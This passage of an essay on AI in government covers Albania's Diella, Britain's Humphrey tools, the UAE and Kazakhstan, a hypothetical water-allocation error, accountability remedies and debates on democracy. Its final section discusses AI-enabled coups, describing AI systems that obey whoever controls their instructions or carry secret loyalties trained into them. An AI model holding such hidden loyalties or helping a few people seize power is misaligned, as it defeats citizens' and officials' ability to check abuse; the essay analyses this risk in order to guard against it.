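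According to GeenStijl's *Albanië, van harte!*, Rama said in October 2025 that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 AI assistants, one for each member of parliament. But Albania's parliament has 140 members, and Rama's Socialist Party holds 83 of the seats. If only the governing party gets assistants, they could make it harder for the opposition to hold the government to account. Three months later, it was unclear how many of the assistants existed, according to a report carried by Rambler.

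### Britain, the Emirates and Kazakhstan

The British government's Humphrey tools, launched in January 2025, have a much more limited role, helping officials with particular kinds of paperwork. Consult sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes, Parlex searches parliamentary debates, Minute takes notes of meetings, Lex helps with legal research, and Redbox summarises and drafts documents.

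None of these tools has any legal power, and officials can ignore or correct what they produce. In a trial for the Scottish government, Consult and officials found nearly the same themes in more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures. The government reported that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The tools are separate applications for civil servants and do not negotiate with each other. Their influence is still easy to overlook, because a minister who reads only the themes may never see a complaint that fits none of them.

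In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. An advisory member has no vote, so ministers keep the legal authority to decide. The announcement left open whether the cabinet's system would share information with the systems advising those boards. If one model advises them all, the arrangement is closer to a single general system than to a group of specialists.

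Kazakhstan went beyond advice in October 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board. A vote counts even if no official acts on it. A human director who votes carelessly can lose her seat or be sued, but those penalties would do little to deter SKAI. To judge either country's system, outsiders would need to know how often its advice or vote changed a decision and how those decisions turned out.

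These cases don't yet test the idea of dividing government among many AI systems, because none is known to involve several systems with separate mandates deciding linked questions. They do show that the title a government gives an AI system can overstate or understate its actual power.

### One harm and several suppliers

Under the Albanian court's rule, the official or body with the legal power remains responsible. This is easy to apply when one system helps one official, but harder when several systems contribute to the same mistake.

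Suppose the region sets each farm's water allocation by multiplying its estimated need by the share of total demand that the reservoirs can meet. One company supplies the farming system and another supplies the water system, and both contracts allow errors of up to 10 per cent. An orchard needs 100 units and the reservoirs can meet all demand, but the farming system estimates the need at 90 units and the water system estimates that the reservoirs can meet only 90 per cent of demand. The orchard gets 81 units, and its trees die because they need at least 85 to survive.

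Both suppliers kept to their contracts. If either estimate had been right, the orchard would have received 90 units and survived, so each supplier can truthfully say that its error alone would have done no lasting harm. The official who approved the allocation can say that both figures came from approved systems. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about human officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. AI adds to the problem because some of those involved are systems that nobody can punish or shame, and because their developers may be unable to explain a particular error.

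The region should answer to the farmer and compensate her first, because it made the decision and she had no say in choosing its suppliers. It can then try to recover the money from its suppliers under contracts that cover combined errors. If the law instead made her prove which supplier was at fault, she might need two sets of technical experts and several years.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to name a human official for each mandate. If the region named one official for water and another for farming, it would also need a named official for the combined decision, with the power to suspend either system. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for multiplying the two systems' figures together.

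That official needs enough time as well. If the systems produce 600 allocations in an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they can barely control. It would be better for the official to check the allocations that would cut a farm's supply the most, along with a random sample of the rest, and to answer for how well those checks work.

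Decision records would help both her and the farmer, provided the farmer is allowed to see them. In the orchard case, the record should show the two estimates, the versions of the systems that produced them, the formula that combined them and any changes an official made. Investigators could then see at once that two errors had multiplied. A written explanation from a language model is a poor substitute, because the model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

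She would also need somewhere to appeal. A tribunal of farming experts might correct the estimate of what her trees needed but have no authority to question the water forecast. A body outside both domains could examine the whole decision, and it should be able to order compensation or a new allocation, not just publish a criticism. It might use AI auditors, preferably ones that run on different models from the systems it reviews. It will know less about orchards than the specialists, so it will need expert witnesses and will sometimes be wrong. Its rulings will usually come too late to save the trees, so the official needs the power to suspend a system before anyone appeals.

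Expiry dates guard against a mandate outliving the conditions it suited. If the farming system's mandate ended every two years, the assembly would have to review the system's record before renewing the mandate, and could also settle any new boundary disputes. But the deadline would achieve little if the region had dismissed everyone who could do the work without AI, since the assembly would then have to renew the mandate however poor the record. A mandate that lapsed during a drought could also leave nobody in charge of the sluices. The law should therefore specify who takes over, and that person should practise doing so.

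Control of the coordinating system probably matters most, because whoever sets its instructions can influence every domain, including the trade-offs between them. Public ownership isn't enough, since Diella's makers worked for a state agency and still came under suspicion. The region could have one office run the coordinating system and another approve changes to its instructions. It could also publish each change before it takes effect, except in emergencies. These rules would slow repairs but make it much harder for one person to redirect the whole government unnoticed.

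A named official and an outside appeal would help the orchard's owner most, but neither would work well without records. Expiry dates and control of the coordinating system protect citizens who have not yet been harmed.

### Stronger representation or more concentrated power

Optimists about political AI think it could make governments more accountable to citizens. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues that AI could make citizens much better informed and give them agents that follow political decisions on their behalf, provided the agents serve their users. In the drought region, a farmer's agent could read every change to the relief rules and warn her about the one that affected her. This could make up for some of the lost understanding in Bonomi's model.

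In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, so its effect on democracy depends on who that is. One of their favourite examples is Takahiro Anno, a Japanese engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered thousands of voters' questions. He lost, but won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament the following year. Such an avatar gives voters more access than a busy candidate could, but it is less clear that the candidate learns from the conversations, which representation also requires. Schneier and Sanders also want governments to develop public AI models, so that democracies don't have to rely on a few companies.

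The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey are much more pessimistic in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. This could happen even if nobody intends harm. If the relief office's staff stop judging hard cases, they may lose the ability to notice when the farming system gets one wrong. Hartzog and Silbey may underestimate how poorly some institutions already work, since a farmer who waits eight months for relief gains little from having a person handle the claim. But a government can use AI to speed up routine claims and still have its staff decide enough hard cases to stay good at judging them.

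A worse danger is that AI could let a few people rule without anyone else's cooperation, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes these people refuse. AI systems that replaced them might obey anyone who controlled their instructions, or might have secret loyalties that someone had trained into them.

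Dividing government among specialised AI systems would reduce the danger of abuse of power only if different people controlled them. A governor who wanted to punish a hostile valley might once have needed an engineer to close the sluices, a clerk to reject the relief claims and an accountant to move the money. If one password can change the instructions of the water, farming and budget systems, a governor who has it can do all of this without their help.
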